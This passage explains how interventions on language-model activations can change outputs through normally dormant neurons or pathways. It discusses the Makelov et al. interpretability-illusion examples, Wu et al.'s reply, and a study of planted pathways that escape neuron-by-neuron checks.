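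Another of their examples shows how this can mislead. Three neurons take a vector of four numbers as input, and the model outputs "A" if their activations add up to more than zero. There are two natural inputs of type A and two of type B. The researcher adds the difference in means, at its natural size, to the B inputs.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
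| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts make the model output "A". The first works only through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second works through neuron 1, which the model also uses to output "A" on natural inputs. The two shifts would look equally successful from the outputs alone. Comparing the neurons that become active after each intervention with those active on natural inputs would reveal the difference.

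A normally silent neuron may work well for a developer who only wants to change the behaviour. But its usual silence casts doubt on the claim that the intervention has found how the model normally produces "A".

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in 2023, for directions that combine several neurons. In their toy network, an input x gives three neurons the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

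0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Without intervention, neuron 3 determines the output, since neuron 1 varies but has no effect and neuron 2 could have an effect but never varies. If we run the network on 1 and copy in activations from a run on 5 along the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though neuron 3 hasn't changed. This happens because patching along that direction adds half of the difference in neuron 1 between the two runs to neuron 2.

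They then found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". They used an optimiser to search one MLP layer for a direction that would switch the model's choice. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent once they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the *whole* layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name, which suggests that the layer doesn't normally help with this choice. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

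Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as a fact about representations spread over many neurons. They also point out that the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which left hardly any success to explain. This is a fair criticism of the GPT-2 example. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift the patch produced still matters, because several components usually share a task and three such shifts together would change the answer.

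Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the test also rejects neuron 3, the neuron that causes the behaviour. Removing the part of neuron 3's direction that can't affect the output reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, but only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also passes this corrected test, so the toy network is too simple to show whether the test works.

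In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (not the Liu who pushed single neurons) studied how often interventions on real models succeed this way by planting pathways that stay inactive on ordinary prompts. When an optimiser searched the altered models for a direction that controlled gender, 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, provided those pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 percent.

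The results for unaltered models are more reassuring. Across four models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions, including shifts of up to five times the difference in means, depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes depended on such neurons. Liu treats these cases only as candidates because, without a planted pathway, nobody knows which mechanism is normal.

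The low figures come from a check that examines each neuron separately. When Liu spread a planted pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the successes that relied on the pathway. An experiment that sets hundreds of neurons to individually normal values could therefore work through an unnatural combination of those values, and this check would probably miss it.
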